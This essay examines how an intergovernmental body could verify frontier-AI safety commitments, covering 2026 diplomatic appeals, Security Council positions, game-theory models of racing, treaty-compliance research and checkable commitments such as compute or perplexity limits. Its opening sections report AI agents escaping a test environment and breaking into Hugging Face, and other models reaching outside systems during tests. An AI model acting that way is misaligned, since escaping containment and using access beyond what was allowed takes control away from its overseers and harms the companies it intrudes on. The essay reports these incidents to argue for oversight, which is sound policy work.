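# How to Design an Intergovernmental Body That Can Verify AI Safety Commitments

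## What a verifying body does and why governments are discussing one

A verifying body is an organization that states create to gather and judge evidence on whether its members keep an agreement. Most existing ones deal with weapons, and three are the usual comparisons for AI. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) audits nuclear material and inspects nuclear sites to check that states do not divert material from peaceful uses to weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) oversees the destruction of chemical weapons and inspects chemical plants to check that nobody makes new ones. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO), whose treaty is not yet in force, runs a worldwide network of stations that detect signs of nuclear explosions, and passes the data to its member states, which judge for themselves what happened.

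No verifying body exists for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The idea had been discussed in academic papers, and heads of government took it up in 2026, after AI agents (models that carry out tasks on computers by themselves) reached outside systems during tests that summer. In July, agents being tested by the US company OpenAI escaped their closed environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions by the agents over five days. Anthropic, a rival US developer, reported four cases in which its models reached real outside systems during similar tests.

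### The call of September 2026

On September 21, 2026, the leaders of Finland and Norway released a one-page appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Leaders or ministers of 20 countries had signed it, along with the president of the European Commission. The count was 21 countries when the Dutch government published the text a day later (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). The list extends beyond the usual European countries, such as Germany, Spain and the Netherlands, to Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya, South Africa, Kazakhstan, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates.

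The signatories want companies to accept mandatory testing before release, carried out by independent evaluators with enough access to assess the risks. They want governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious safety incidents. They also want UN member states to explore creating an international institution that could set standards, "enable verification" and bring states together when a model crosses a capability threshold, an agreed level of ability above which it counts as more dangerous.

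The wording is cautious, since exploring an institution commits nobody to founding one. "Enable verification" is also looser than "verify compliance", the phrase in Stanciuc's summary, though the drafters may not have intended a distinction. A body that verifies compliance reaches its own judgment on its members, while one that enables verification might only supply test methods, secure facilities or data and leave governments to judge compliance, roughly as the CTBTO does.

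The United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India did not sign. The United States and China matter most because they dominate the development of frontier models. A body of only the September signatories would have few of the relevant companies to inspect.

### What the powers and the companies told the Security Council

A UN Security Council meeting on September 23 showed that the non-signatories did not all have the same reason for not signing. France convened the meeting, which was the Council's first specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI.

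The United States opposed the idea. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). He added that worries about control of AI were "not a reason to pause its further development" or to constrain it with a new global structure (ABC News, *Tech leaders to UN*, 2026). This was settled policy; at a Council meeting a year earlier, Kratsios had already rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI" by international bodies, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. The summer's incidents had evidently not changed the administration's view of international institutions, although it did agree to a narrow deal with China on AI incidents.

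China took nearly the opposite position. The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026) reported that it called for shared global governance, and The Irish Times's *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) described Beijing as not opposed to international oversight within the UN framework. China also has its own candidate to host shared governance, the World AI Cooperation Organization, which it first proposed in 2025. But its ambassador, Fu Cong, insisted that every country should be free to choose its AI technology, warned against technology blocs that force others to take sides, and urged countries to promote open-source models. A government can support shared governance and a UN forum on AI but still refuse to let foreign inspectors into its data centers.

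Britain and France had not signed the call but clearly wanted something similar. The British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, promised to make AI central to the UK's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies and to seek a single set of global safety standards. The French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, compared the moment to the dawn of the atomic age and said the international community must now regulate AI.

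The UN Security Council also heard from a scientist and three company heads, whose requests differed. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, asked for the most. He wanted developers to prove the safety of each system to outside experts before training it and again before releasing it, and to report all security incidents. He also called for compulsory liability insurance and for governments to license frontier AI, as they do medicine, aviation and nuclear energy. Licensing is a much stronger demand than verification because it needs an authority that can refuse permission before training begins.

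Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can align, monitor and secure them. His international requests, as reported in Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), were more modest: common standards for measuring capabilities and assessing risks, fast and accurate incident reporting, and secure channels for sharing news of vulnerabilities and threats. But he also argued that competing countries had come together over powerful new technologies before, and that the big decisions "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone", as quoted in BNN Bloomberg's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026).

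Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, came closest to asking for a verifying body. Xinhua lists three proposals of his. The first was for narrow agreements that every country can support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. The second was for evaluation and verification systems that would let states assess frontier models and check that others keep their commitments. The third was for common testing standards and a system for notifying other states of AI incidents that matter for global security. Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, whose company was affected by the July incident, wanted companies to hand over full records of what their agents do.

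Altman and Amodei have commercial reasons to prefer rules that also bind their competitors, and Bengio acknowledged that many people suspect the companies' warnings are a marketing stunt. That suspicion is one more reason to want evidence from someone other than the companies, though it doesn't count against the proposals.

At a UN discussion of AI governance, Secretary-General António Guterres also stressed common baselines for frontier systems and common methods to verify them, as a co-chair recalled in a United Nations transcript. In November 2026 he called for a framework with independent oversight within a year, which is a very short deadline for a treaty.

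The texts that governments and companies produced that month were softer. The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, which Government.nl (2026) published on November 10, acknowledges that no state, company or international organization can manage all the risks alone. The same day, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral signed a parallel Paris Call, whose promises include shutdown mechanisms for their systems. The French safety group CeSIA thinks the call lacks teeth, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

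### Why a promise may not be enough

Suppose two states, A and B, each decide whether to restrain their AI developers (for example, by delaying the riskiest training until safeguards are ready) or let them race. The numbers below are invented and represent only how much each state likes each outcome.

| | B restrains | B races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A restrains | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
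| A races | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

Both states prefer shared restraint (3 each) to a shared race (1 each). But A does better by racing, whatever B does. A gets 4 rather than 3 if B restrains itself, and 1 rather than 0 if B races. The same is true for B, so both race and get 1 each. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

AI may not fit this table. Someone who thinks that a reckless developer endangers everyone, including its own country, would put the value of racing alone well below 4. If that value is 2, neither state wants to cheat on a partner that keeps its word, and the only reason to race is fear that the partner is already racing. If A believes that B will restrain with probability $p$, then restraint is worth $3p$ to A on average and racing is worth $2p + (1-p)$, or $1 + p$. Restraint is the better choice when $p$ is above one half. In this version, A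 lacks only confidence in B, so reliable information about B is nearly all it needs to choose restraint.

With the original 4, information alone does nothing in a single round. A could know for certain that B was restraining itself and would still gain by racing. It starts to matter when the relationship goes on for years and each state can react to what it learns. Say that both restrain, and that if either ever catches the other cheating, both race from then on. A year of cheating gains a state 1 point (4 instead of 3). Getting caught costs it 2 points (1 instead of 3) in every later year. If each year counts for 80% as much as the one before, those later losses add up to 8 points in present terms. So cheating doesn't pay as long as the yearly chance of detection is at least one in eight, or 12.5%. More generally, if next year counts for a fraction $\delta$ of this year, the chance of detection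 $q$ has to satisfy

$$q \ge \frac{1-\delta}{2\delta}.$$

A one-in-eight chance seems easy for inspectors to achieve, and verification is relatively easy in the toy model. Two changes to the model make it harder.

The first is false alarms. Suppose the inspectors wrongly accuse each innocent state one year in ten, and any accusation ends the deal. The required detection rate then rises from 12.5% to about 34%, partly because an innocent state risks an accusation anyway and partly because an agreement that will probably collapse soon is worth less to its members. Inspectors therefore need to avoid false accusations as well as detect violations.

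The second is the value of a head start. If a year's head start in AI is worth 12 points rather than 4, the gain from cheating is 9, which is more than the 8 points that a cheater stands to lose. A cheater then comes out ahead even if it is certain to be caught at the end of the year. Faster detection helps by shortening the head start, and so do penalties beyond the return to racing. This seems like the most worrying feature of the AI case, because nobody knows how much a secret one-year lead would be worth, and AI companies talk as if it were worth a great deal.

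Inspection cannot remove every obstacle to an agreement. In this model, each state keeps its promises because the other could go back to racing, and a state that has dismantled its program, or never had one, cannot make that threat. Inspection also doesn't help if a government ranks the outcomes differently. Kratsios's remarks read most naturally as a claim that shared restraint is worse for the United States than open competition. For a government that believes this, the 3 in the table for shared restraint should be lower than the 1 for open competition, and proof that China was keeping its promises would not persuade it to join. Bengio's reply is that everyone loses the race, and that it "is not a law of nature" but the product of choices, first of all the companies' own. They disagree about how dangerous the technology is. Scientific assessments, such as those of the UN panel that Bengio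 co-chairs, might shift that disagreement, but inspection reports on who keeps which promise probably won't.

The table also oversimplifies AI by treating each state as a single actor that decides whether its country races. Private companies train most frontier models, so a government may sincerely promise restraint without knowing what its own developers are doing. This problem has come up before in arms control, for instance with the chemical industry, but a verifying body for AI would face it from the start.

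### Monitoring, verification, compliance and enforcement

People often use these four words interchangeably, which hides disagreements. In a concrete version of Amodei's first proposal, member states would promise that no company on their territory will release a frontier model before testing whether it can help someone build a biological weapon.

Monitoring means collecting information about what members do. Here it would cover test reports, release dates and any incidents that companies report. Verification means using that information to judge whether a member is keeping this specific commitment, including whether the test took place before the release, was run on the same model and was serious. Compliance is behavior that matches the commitment, whatever its cause. Moldova, which signed the September call, would presumably comply from the start because no company there trains frontier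 models. Enforcement is what the other members do to a state that breaks its commitment, from public criticism to sanctions.

Monitoring can exist without verification, and verification without enforcement. An incident hotline provides monitoring without any judgment about compliance, and a body can prove a violation but have no power to act on it. By these definitions, Altman asked the Council almost entirely for monitoring and the standards that make it possible. Amodei also asked for verification. Bengio's licenses would add a form of enforcement, because a regulator can withhold or withdraw them. The United States objected to global governance as such, and it is unclear whether it would object as strongly to a body that only monitored. Its incident deal with China suggests that it may tolerate some exchange of information, at least between two governments and outside any institution.

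### The decisions that follow

The founders of a verifying body must therefore settle a series of questions, each of which limits the answers to the next. The first is what exactly members promise, and whether an outsider could tell if they had kept it. The September call includes "Keep AI under human control" almost word for word, but no inspector could check that as written. The next question is which states must join before restraint makes sense for any of them, given that the two leading states stayed away in September. Because companies do the training, drafters must also decide whether international inspectors examine the developers directly or check the work of national regulators.

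Members must next decide how much inspectors can see and how often they can visit. Too little access could lead to missed violations or false alarms, and too much could expose trade or military secrets. Yearly visits may be too infrequent if a lead of a few months is valuable. Members must also settle who controls the inspectors, which in practice means who appoints them, who pays them and whether a state under suspicion can block a visit. AI models improve within months and treaties usually take years to amend, so members will want ways to update their duties, suspend a duty in an emergency, or leave the agreement. Finally, they have to decide, preferably in advance, what happens when inspectors find a violation, because in the simple model above a promise holds only if a potential cheater can foresee a penalty.

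## What research can and cannot say about treaty design and compliance

Researchers in international relations have studied most of these decisions for decades, mainly in trade, arms control, human rights and the environment. They know a fair amount about why states choose one design over another, but much less about whether a design changes how states behave, which is what the founders of a verifying body most need to know.

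### Why states choose the designs they choose

*The Rational Design of International Institutions* (Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal, 2001) proposes a general explanation for why international institutions differ. It assumes that states build institutions deliberately, to serve their own goals, so the design should depend on the problem the states face.

"The Rational Design of International Institutions" describes an institution's design by five features. Membership is who belongs, and scope is which issues the agreement covers. Centralization is how far a single body carries out the important tasks, such as collecting information or settling disputes. Control is how members make collective decisions, especially through voting rules. Flexibility is how the rules adjust to new circumstances.

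Four features describe the problem:

- The distribution problem arises when several deals are possible and states disagree about which to choose.
- The enforcement problem is the strength of the temptation to cheat.
- Number covers both how many states matter to the issue and how unequal they are.
- Uncertainty can concern what other states are doing, what they really want, or the state of the world, meaning the consequences that actions will have.

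Koremenos and colleagues measure the enforcement problem by how much states must value the future for cooperation to hold. In the restraint-or-race game above, if inspectors are certain to catch a cheat, states must value next year at least a third as much as this year. If a year's head start is worth 12 points rather than 4, that minimum rises to 9/11, or about 82%. Two promises about the same technology can therefore differ greatly in how hard they are to enforce.

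From these ingredients the three authors derived 16 conjectures. They then asked the contributors to a special issue of the journal *International Organization* to check them in eight studies, and tallied the results in a closing article, Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal (2001), in *Rational Design*. These are the conjectures that matter most for AI:

| When this increases | States should choose | Findings in the studies |
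| --- | --- | --- |
| Temptation to cheat | More restricted membership | 3 against (2 of them qualified) |
| Temptation to cheat | More centralization | 3 for (1 of them weak), 1 against |
| Uncertainty about others' behavior | More centralization | 2 for, 1 against (qualified) |
| Uncertainty about others' preferences | More restricted membership | 2 for |
| Uncertainty about the state of the world | More flexibility | 5 for |
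| Uncertainty about the state of the world | More power for single members to block decisions | 2 for |
| Inequality among contributors | More unequal control | 1 for (weak) |
| Number of states | Less flexibility | 1 for |

Across all the conjectures, nearly 70% of the findings were strongly positive and about 11% were strongly negative. That is a good result for the framework, but there were only 37 findings.

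Frontier AI scores high on almost every row. States cannot easily see what foreign developers are training, nobody knows what the next models will be able to do, and two countries dominate. The framework therefore predicts a central body that gathers information, rules that are easy to change, and special powers for the United States and China. These predictions can conflict. A veto that protects a state from surprises could also protect one that is hiding something. Koremenos and colleagues point out a similar conflict over membership: a strong temptation to cheat favors a small group, while a dispute over who gains favors a large one.

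The conjecture that states deal with cheating by keeping likely cheaters out of an agreement failed in all three studies that examined it. One of them, by Ronald Mitchell and Patricia Keilbach, looked at problems like river pollution, where one country dumps chemicals and its downstream neighbor suffers. Excluding the polluter from the agreement defeats its purpose. An AI agreement has the same difficulty if the countries least inclined to accept limits also have the most capable developers.

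Even if all the framework's predictions were confirmed, this would show only that states with certain problems chose the predicted designs, not that the designs work. If states that distrust each other tend to create inspectorates, we learn that negotiators expected inspectors to be useful, but not whether the inspectors caught any violations. The framework does offer an indirect argument for effectiveness, that because states abandon institutions that do not serve them, a design that lasts probably benefits its members. But an institution can benefit its members just by appearing to act on a problem. Koremenos and colleagues also accept that many attempts at design fail because governments misjudge their situation.

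The framework also may not fit AI, because it assumes that future gains are large enough to make cooperation possible and sets aside crises in which immediate incentives overwhelm everything else. Governments disagree about whether AI is such a case.

Duffield (2003), in *The Limits of 'Rational Design'*, criticized the project's scope, analytical framework and evidence. He regarded the scope as largely the authors' own choice. He thought the weaknesses in the framework and evidence were more serious and raised doubts about how much of an advance the project was, though further research could repair them. Koremenos and Snidal replied in *Moving Forward, One Step at a Time* (2003) that they had deliberately limited the project to explicit, observable arrangements, and that its case studies contributed more than their number suggests.

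Duffield's doubts about the evidence seem justified for an AI body. Only two of the eight studies dealt mainly with military matters, one on the enlargement of NATO and the other on the treatment of prisoners of war. Neither subject involves inspectors looking for something a government wants to hide. The restriction to explicit arrangements also leaves out one plausible form of AI restraint, in which two governments quietly match each other's caution without signing anything.

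Koremenos later drew on much broader evidence in her book *The Continent of International Law* (2016), which analyzes 234 agreements on economics, the environment, human rights and security, chosen at random from the United Nations' treaty collection. For each one she recorded design provisions such as monitoring, escape clauses (which let a member suspend a duty for a time) and the delegation of tasks to outside bodies. The random selection matters because scholars otherwise tend to study famous treaties, which may be unusual. In an earlier paper from the same project, she found that only about half of the agreements had any provision for settling disputes. States often do without such formal provisions, so a negotiator who wants them for AI will have to argue for them. But this sample, too, only shows what states agree to put in treaties, and we can't learn from it whether the agreements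 with more of these provisions achieved more.

### Is high compliance good news?

States keep most of their treaty promises. Researchers broadly agree on that, but they have argued for thirty years about what it means.

*On Compliance* (1993), by Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, argues that states generally intend to comply with the treaties they sign, because governments negotiate treaties to suit their interests, officials then follow the rules by routine, and openly breaking a rule is embarrassing. In this account, violations usually occur because the text is ambiguous, the state lacks the money or expertise to comply, or changes at home take time. Punishing such a state accomplishes little, and sanctions also burden the states that impose them. The paper therefore recommends managing compliance through openness about what each state is doing, help in settling disputes over the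 text, and technical assistance. This is known as the managerial view.

In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996), George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom accepted that compliance was high but argued that most treaties ask for little more than states would have done anyway, so high compliance without punishment is unsurprising. The important measure is an agreement's depth, which is how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. Deeper agreements usually offer larger gains from cheating and so need stronger penalties, a position known as the enforcement view.

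The four companies that signed the Paris Call promised to have shutdown mechanisms. If they already had them, the promise was shallow, because they could keep it without changing anything. If they had instead promised to hold back any model that fails an outside test, even when a competitor is about to release a similar one, some would probably have broken that promise, but it might still have improved safety more. A 100% compliance rate may therefore mean that a body has asked for too little.

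Arms control has seen both kinds of violation. The Soviet Union ran a huge secret biological weapons program after joining the treaty that banned such weapons, and Iraq secretly pursued nuclear weapons while a member of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Both governments understood their obligations and had the means to meet them. The United States and Russia, however, missed the 2012 deadline for destroying their chemical weapons mostly because destroying them safely was slow, expensive and, in the US, locally unpopular. They finished years later, under inspection, and sanctions would hardly have sped up the work.

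Both kinds of noncompliance would probably occur under an AI agreement too. A government might fail to check its developers because it can't hire enough people who know how to test a frontier model, or because a new kind of system doesn't fit the treaty's definitions. It might also hide a training run. Training staff and clarifying definitions would fix the innocent failures, and would cost less than sanctions. But when a promise requires a state to give up a real advantage, the enforcement view seems stronger to me than its rival, because a government that hides a training run already understands the rule.

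### Why the effect of a treaty is hard to measure

States tend to join treaties they would have complied with anyway. Anyone who compares members with nonmembers will therefore attribute to the treaty differences that existed before it, a problem researchers call the selection effect.

An invented example with 100 countries and a treaty against restricting foreign payments shows how large the error can be. Sixty of the countries have open economies and avoid restrictions in 90% of years, whether or not they join the treaty. The other forty have closed economies and avoid restrictions in 30% of years, again whether or not they join. If fifty open countries and ten closed ones join, members will avoid restrictions in 80% of years and nonmembers in 45%. The treaty will appear to improve behavior by 35 percentage points, although it has no effect. A researcher who knows which economies are open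 can compare members with nonmembers separately among open and closed economies, and the gap disappears. She cannot do the same for differences that nobody has measured, such as a finance minister's private convictions.

The best-known dispute over this problem concerns a real promise of that kind, which members of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) make under Article VIII of its founding agreement. Members that accept this duty may not restrict payments for everyday international transactions, such as imports, without the Fund's approval. Members could delay accepting it indefinitely, and many waited decades. Because the Fund published yearly records of each country's restrictions, researchers could compare countries that had accepted the duty with those that had not.

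In *International Law and State Behavior* (2000), Beth Simmons controlled statistically for economic and political conditions and found that governments that had accepted Article VIII were less likely to impose restrictions. Governments were also more likely to accept the duty, and to keep it, if other countries in their region did. Simmons concluded that governments probably complied mainly because they were competing for business, rather than because of pressure from the IMF.

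Jana von Stein reexamined the question in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (2005). The IMF had encouraged countries to remove their restrictions before accepting Article VIII, so the countries that accepted had already shown they could manage without them. Von Stein estimated the decision to accept and the later behavior together, in a model that allowed the same unmeasured causes to influence both. She estimated that the legal commitment had little effect of its own.

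Simmons and Daniel Hopkins replied the same year that a treaty can both screen its members and constrain them. They objected to the strong statistical assumptions in von Stein's model and argued that selection explained little of the gap between her estimates and Simmons's 2000 estimates. They thought the main problem was that the answer depended too much on the choice of model. So before making new estimates, they matched countries that had accepted the duty with similar countries that had not, which, according to PoliSciData, significantly reduces this dependence. Their results were close to Simmons's original ones.

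Neither method settles the dispute. Matching can only balance factors that researchers have measured, so it doesn't rule out the hidden causes that worried von Stein. Her model addresses hidden causes, but only by assuming a particular statistical form for them. This was also a favorable case for research, with good yearly records and many countries joining at different times. An AI agreement would be harder to study because it would have few important members and much less public data.

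Screening can be useful in a treaty, however. Koremenos and colleagues describe it as a purpose of membership rules, because if joining is burdensome, the states that join reveal that they value the agreement. They note that states unwilling to give up nuclear weapons have generally stayed out of the Non-Proliferation Treaty rather than signing and disobeying. If states race only because they fear each other, such a signal could prevent a race even if the state sending it would have behaved the same way without the treaty. A study that compared members with nonmembers could easily miss that benefit. The signal works only if joining is burdensome, though, which is another argument against shallow promises.

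### What 224 studies of treaties found

Steven Hoffman, Mathieu Poirier and colleagues published the broadest review of treaty effects in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2022. They searched about 24,000 records and found 224 quantitative studies, of which 82 had enough detail for their results to be combined statistically. The analysis covered 53 treaties.

Treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. In every other field, the reviewers found no significant effect in the intended direction, according to a policy brief by the two lead researchers (Poirier and Hoffman, *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*). Studies associated the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child with an increase in child labor, and the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the main postwar trade agreement, with a decrease.

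The reviewers also compared four kinds of provision: transparency (sharing information), oversight (monitoring), complaint procedures and enforcement. In an interview for Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*, Poirier defined enforcement as the possibility that a court, committee or other legal authority will impose a specific sanction or consequence. Outside trade and finance, only enforcement was associated with better results. Trade and finance treaties worked with or without it.

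At first sight this settles the old argument in favor of the enforcement view. Poirier and Hoffman go nearly that far, advising that new treaties outside trade and finance are unlikely to be worth the effort without enforcement. But the number of treaties behind the finding is very small, as figures in Down To Earth's *More harm than good* make clear:

| Field | Treaties evaluated | With enforcement provisions |
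| --- | --- | --- |
| Trade and finance | 20 | 9 |
| Environment | 5 | 2 |
| Human rights, humanitarian, maritime and security | 28 | 0 |

The favorable evidence on enforcement outside trade and finance therefore comes from studies of two environmental treaties. *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, the reviewers' published plan, already included this comparison, so they did not find it by searching through their data, but the evidence still covers only those two treaties.

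Selection may partly explain two other findings. Treaties negotiated in smaller groups seemed to do better, perhaps because large groups weaken the text, but small groups can also choose partners who already agree. Studies also found larger effects right after signing than after ratification or entry into force. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that the negotiations themselves change minds, but governments may also sign when they are already changing their policies, much as the IMF's members removed restrictions before they accepted Article VIII.

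### How far this carries over to security agreements

The review provides no direct evidence about enforcement in security treaties, because none of the security treaties it evaluated had enforcement mechanisms. It also omits treaties that nobody had studied quantitatively. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets its members suspend a violator's rights, which seems to meet Poirier's definition of enforcement. Either no usable study of it existed or the reviewers classified it differently, and in both cases the review provides little evidence about one of the closest precedents for AI.

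The lack of a measurable effect is also weaker evidence against security treaties than it sounds. Trade economists can count shipments every month, but someone evaluating a ban on nuclear weapons has to estimate from a handful of cases how many countries would have built them without it. A treaty could prevent one disaster in fifty years and be well worth having, yet its effect would not show up in a statistical test. Poirier and Hoffman themselves say that many treaties have either failed or not been studied rigorously enough.

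The success of trade treaties is hard to transfer to AI for another reason. An exporter that faces an illegal tariff knows at once and complains to its government, which can raise tariffs in return. So the injured parties do much of the monitoring and enforcement of trade agreements. But a country may not notice that a rival has secretly trained a forbidden model until the model is in use, and by then the rival has a head start.

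This also affects how to read the poor result for oversight. Many human rights treaties rely on committees that review reports written by governments. Inspectors who take samples in a chemical plant, or who might one day examine a data center's records, do something quite different, but the review's broad category of oversight does not distinguish between the two. The result is therefore not a reason for an AI body to spend its money on sanctions rather than inspectors, since members cannot punish secret violations until someone detects them.

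### Using this evidence for a body with no track record

None of this research can predict how well an AI verification body would work, but it suggests how its founders should use precedents and what they should record from the start.

- Choose precedents by how tempting and how easy to hide a violation would be, rather than by subject. For common testing formats, where nobody gains much by deviating, technical standards are a reasonable comparison. For limits on training, weapons treaties are closer, and case histories will have to do most of the work because the statistics are so thin.
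- Treat the popularity of a provision as evidence that states will accept it. Its effectiveness needs separate evidence.
- Collect a baseline before the agreement takes effect. Researchers should record how developers test and release models in all the important countries, including those likely to stay out. This won't remove hidden differences between joiners and holdouts, but later evaluators will at least know what each country was doing beforehand.
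- Look for compliance that hurt. One documented case of a developer holding back a finished model because of the agreement, while a competitor went ahead, is more informative than a hundred reports of tests that companies would have run anyway.
- Record why each violation happened. If most come from untrained regulators or unclear definitions, the body needs more technical staff. If they come from concealment, it needs better detection and stronger penalties.
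- Write down in advance what each provision should achieve and by when. Koremenos and colleagues point out that planned renegotiation is less useful when outside noise hides an agreement's effects. AI changes so quickly that a general measure such as "fewer incidents" would be very noisy, so a narrower one, such as the share of new models tested before release, would be a better basis for the first review.

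## Writing commitments that an outsider can check

Some of the best evidence that the wording of a promise affects compliance comes from oil tankers. Until the 1950s, tankers that had delivered their cargo took on sea water as ballast in some of their empty tanks, washed out the others, and discharged the oily mixture before reaching port. Mitchell (1995), in *International Regulation of Intentional Discharges of Oil into the Ocean*, estimates that only about 0.4% of the cargo was left in the tanks, but for an average tanker that meant 400 tons per voyage.

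In 1969, governments agreed to limit a tanker's oil discharge per voyage to one part in 15,000 of its cargo capacity, which is less than 7 of those 400 tons. In the 1970s they also began to require equipment, such as separate ballast tanks that never hold oil. *Regime Design Matters* (Mitchell, 1994) found much higher compliance with the equipment rule. Owners and captains had strong financial reasons to break either rule, and both rules applied to the same countries over the same years. So the selection effect can't explain the difference in compliance, and differences in depth probably can't either.

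The discharge limit was hard to check because someone had to catch a ship in the act, often at night and far from land, and then prove which ship had left the slick. The equipment rule was easier to check because an inspector can look for a ballast tank in any port on any day. A captain could also ignore the discharge limit on his own, while an owner who wanted to leave out the equipment needed a shipyard, an insurer and a certifying firm to go along, and none of them gained from the violation. In a companion article, Mitchell (1994) described a system that "coerced compliance by preventing most violations".

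People drafting AI rules should therefore look for promises that leave lasting evidence and that nobody can break alone. But the tanker rules had an advantage that is rare in AI, because checking the equipment came close to checking the pollution itself. A ship with separate ballast tanks has much less oily water to dump, whatever its captain wants. A safety test, by contrast, does not make a model less dangerous unless someone acts on the result.

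### Quantities, procedures and outcomes

AI commitments differ in the same way. Some concern quantities, some concern procedures, and some concern outcomes.

| Promise | What an inspector could observe | How a violator could keep only the letter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Quantity: cap on training compute | Chips, electricity use, logs of work | Split one run into two that each stay under the cap |
| Quantity: declare large training runs | The declaration, its date, activity at the site | Declare hundreds of vague runs so that the important one doesn't stand out |
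| Procedure: outside testing before release | The tester's report and contract, the identity of the tested model | Pick a friendly tester, allow three days, or use the model in-house without "releasing" it |
| Procedure: report incidents | Reports, their dates, the company's own logs | Call incidents minor, or start the clock late |
| Procedure: secure the model's weights | Access records, results of trial break-ins | Protect the certified building and keep a copy elsewhere |
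| Outcome: the model is safe | Test results and incidents so far | Test only what the model does well |

Quantities, such as the number of computing operations used in training, are relatively easy to check because training a frontier model takes thousands of chips for months. But the number of operations is only a stand-in for danger. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organization RAND, points out that even solid proof that a company stayed below a limit doesn't show that the limit addresses the real concern.

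Procedures are the closest match to the tanker equipment. An inspector can establish whether a test took place, when, and who ran it. To confirm that the company later released the same model, the inspector can compare digital fingerprints. A fingerprint is a short code computed from the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), and it changes if even one weight changes.

Much then depends on how terms such as "release" are defined. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, the safety report published with the model, records that staff began using an early version widely on February 24, after a 24-hour internal review. Anthropic published the card six weeks later, on April 7, and gave access only to selected partners. It also had outsiders test the model, including government organizations. But if a treaty required tests "before release", a lawyer could place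 the deadline at either date, or argue that the model was never released. A rule about release would also not have stopped the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July, because they did so during testing.

The public cares about outcomes, but commitments about outcomes are the hardest for inspectors to check, because a promise that a model is safe covers situations that nobody has tried yet. OpenAI acknowledged in a September note to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". The same month, in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misaligned behavior from "very low" to "low", citing newly disclosed incidents in cybersecurity tests. If a developer with full access to its own models has to revise its judgment like this, a visiting inspector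 can hardly certify that a model is safe. The treaty should therefore put safety in its statement of purpose and limit its binding articles to quantities and procedures.

### The perplexity dispute

Choosing a quantity is harder than it sounds. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed one in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and, at each point, assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). If $p_i$ is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, its score over $N$ tokens is

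$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i .$$

Researchers call $L$ the log-perplexity, or loss. Perplexity is $e^L$, and lower values of both are better. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens every time.

According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), OpenAI's figures fall from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70. Pachocki suggested that developers agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and cross each one only after their ability to understand and monitor AI has reached a set milestone.

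The proposal is attractive because developers already track the number and because it accounts for better training methods, which a compute cap does not. If a new method needs half the compute for the same result, a company under a compute cap can build a stronger model than the drafters intended. An employee of the evaluation group METR, quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), preferred perplexity to compute for roughly this reason.

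Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve and offered to work on shared measures, but he saw three drawbacks to using loss as a limit. The main one is that perplexity depends only on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. It does not reflect reinforcement learning, the second stage, in which the company rewards the model for completing tasks such as writing working code.

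*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) and a Chinese commentary, *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？* (极客慢生活, 2026), give figures for several OpenAI models. The capability scores come from Anthropic's internal index.

| Model | Loss | Capability score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 0.902–0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.902–0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902–0.904 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and let through o3, the more capable model.

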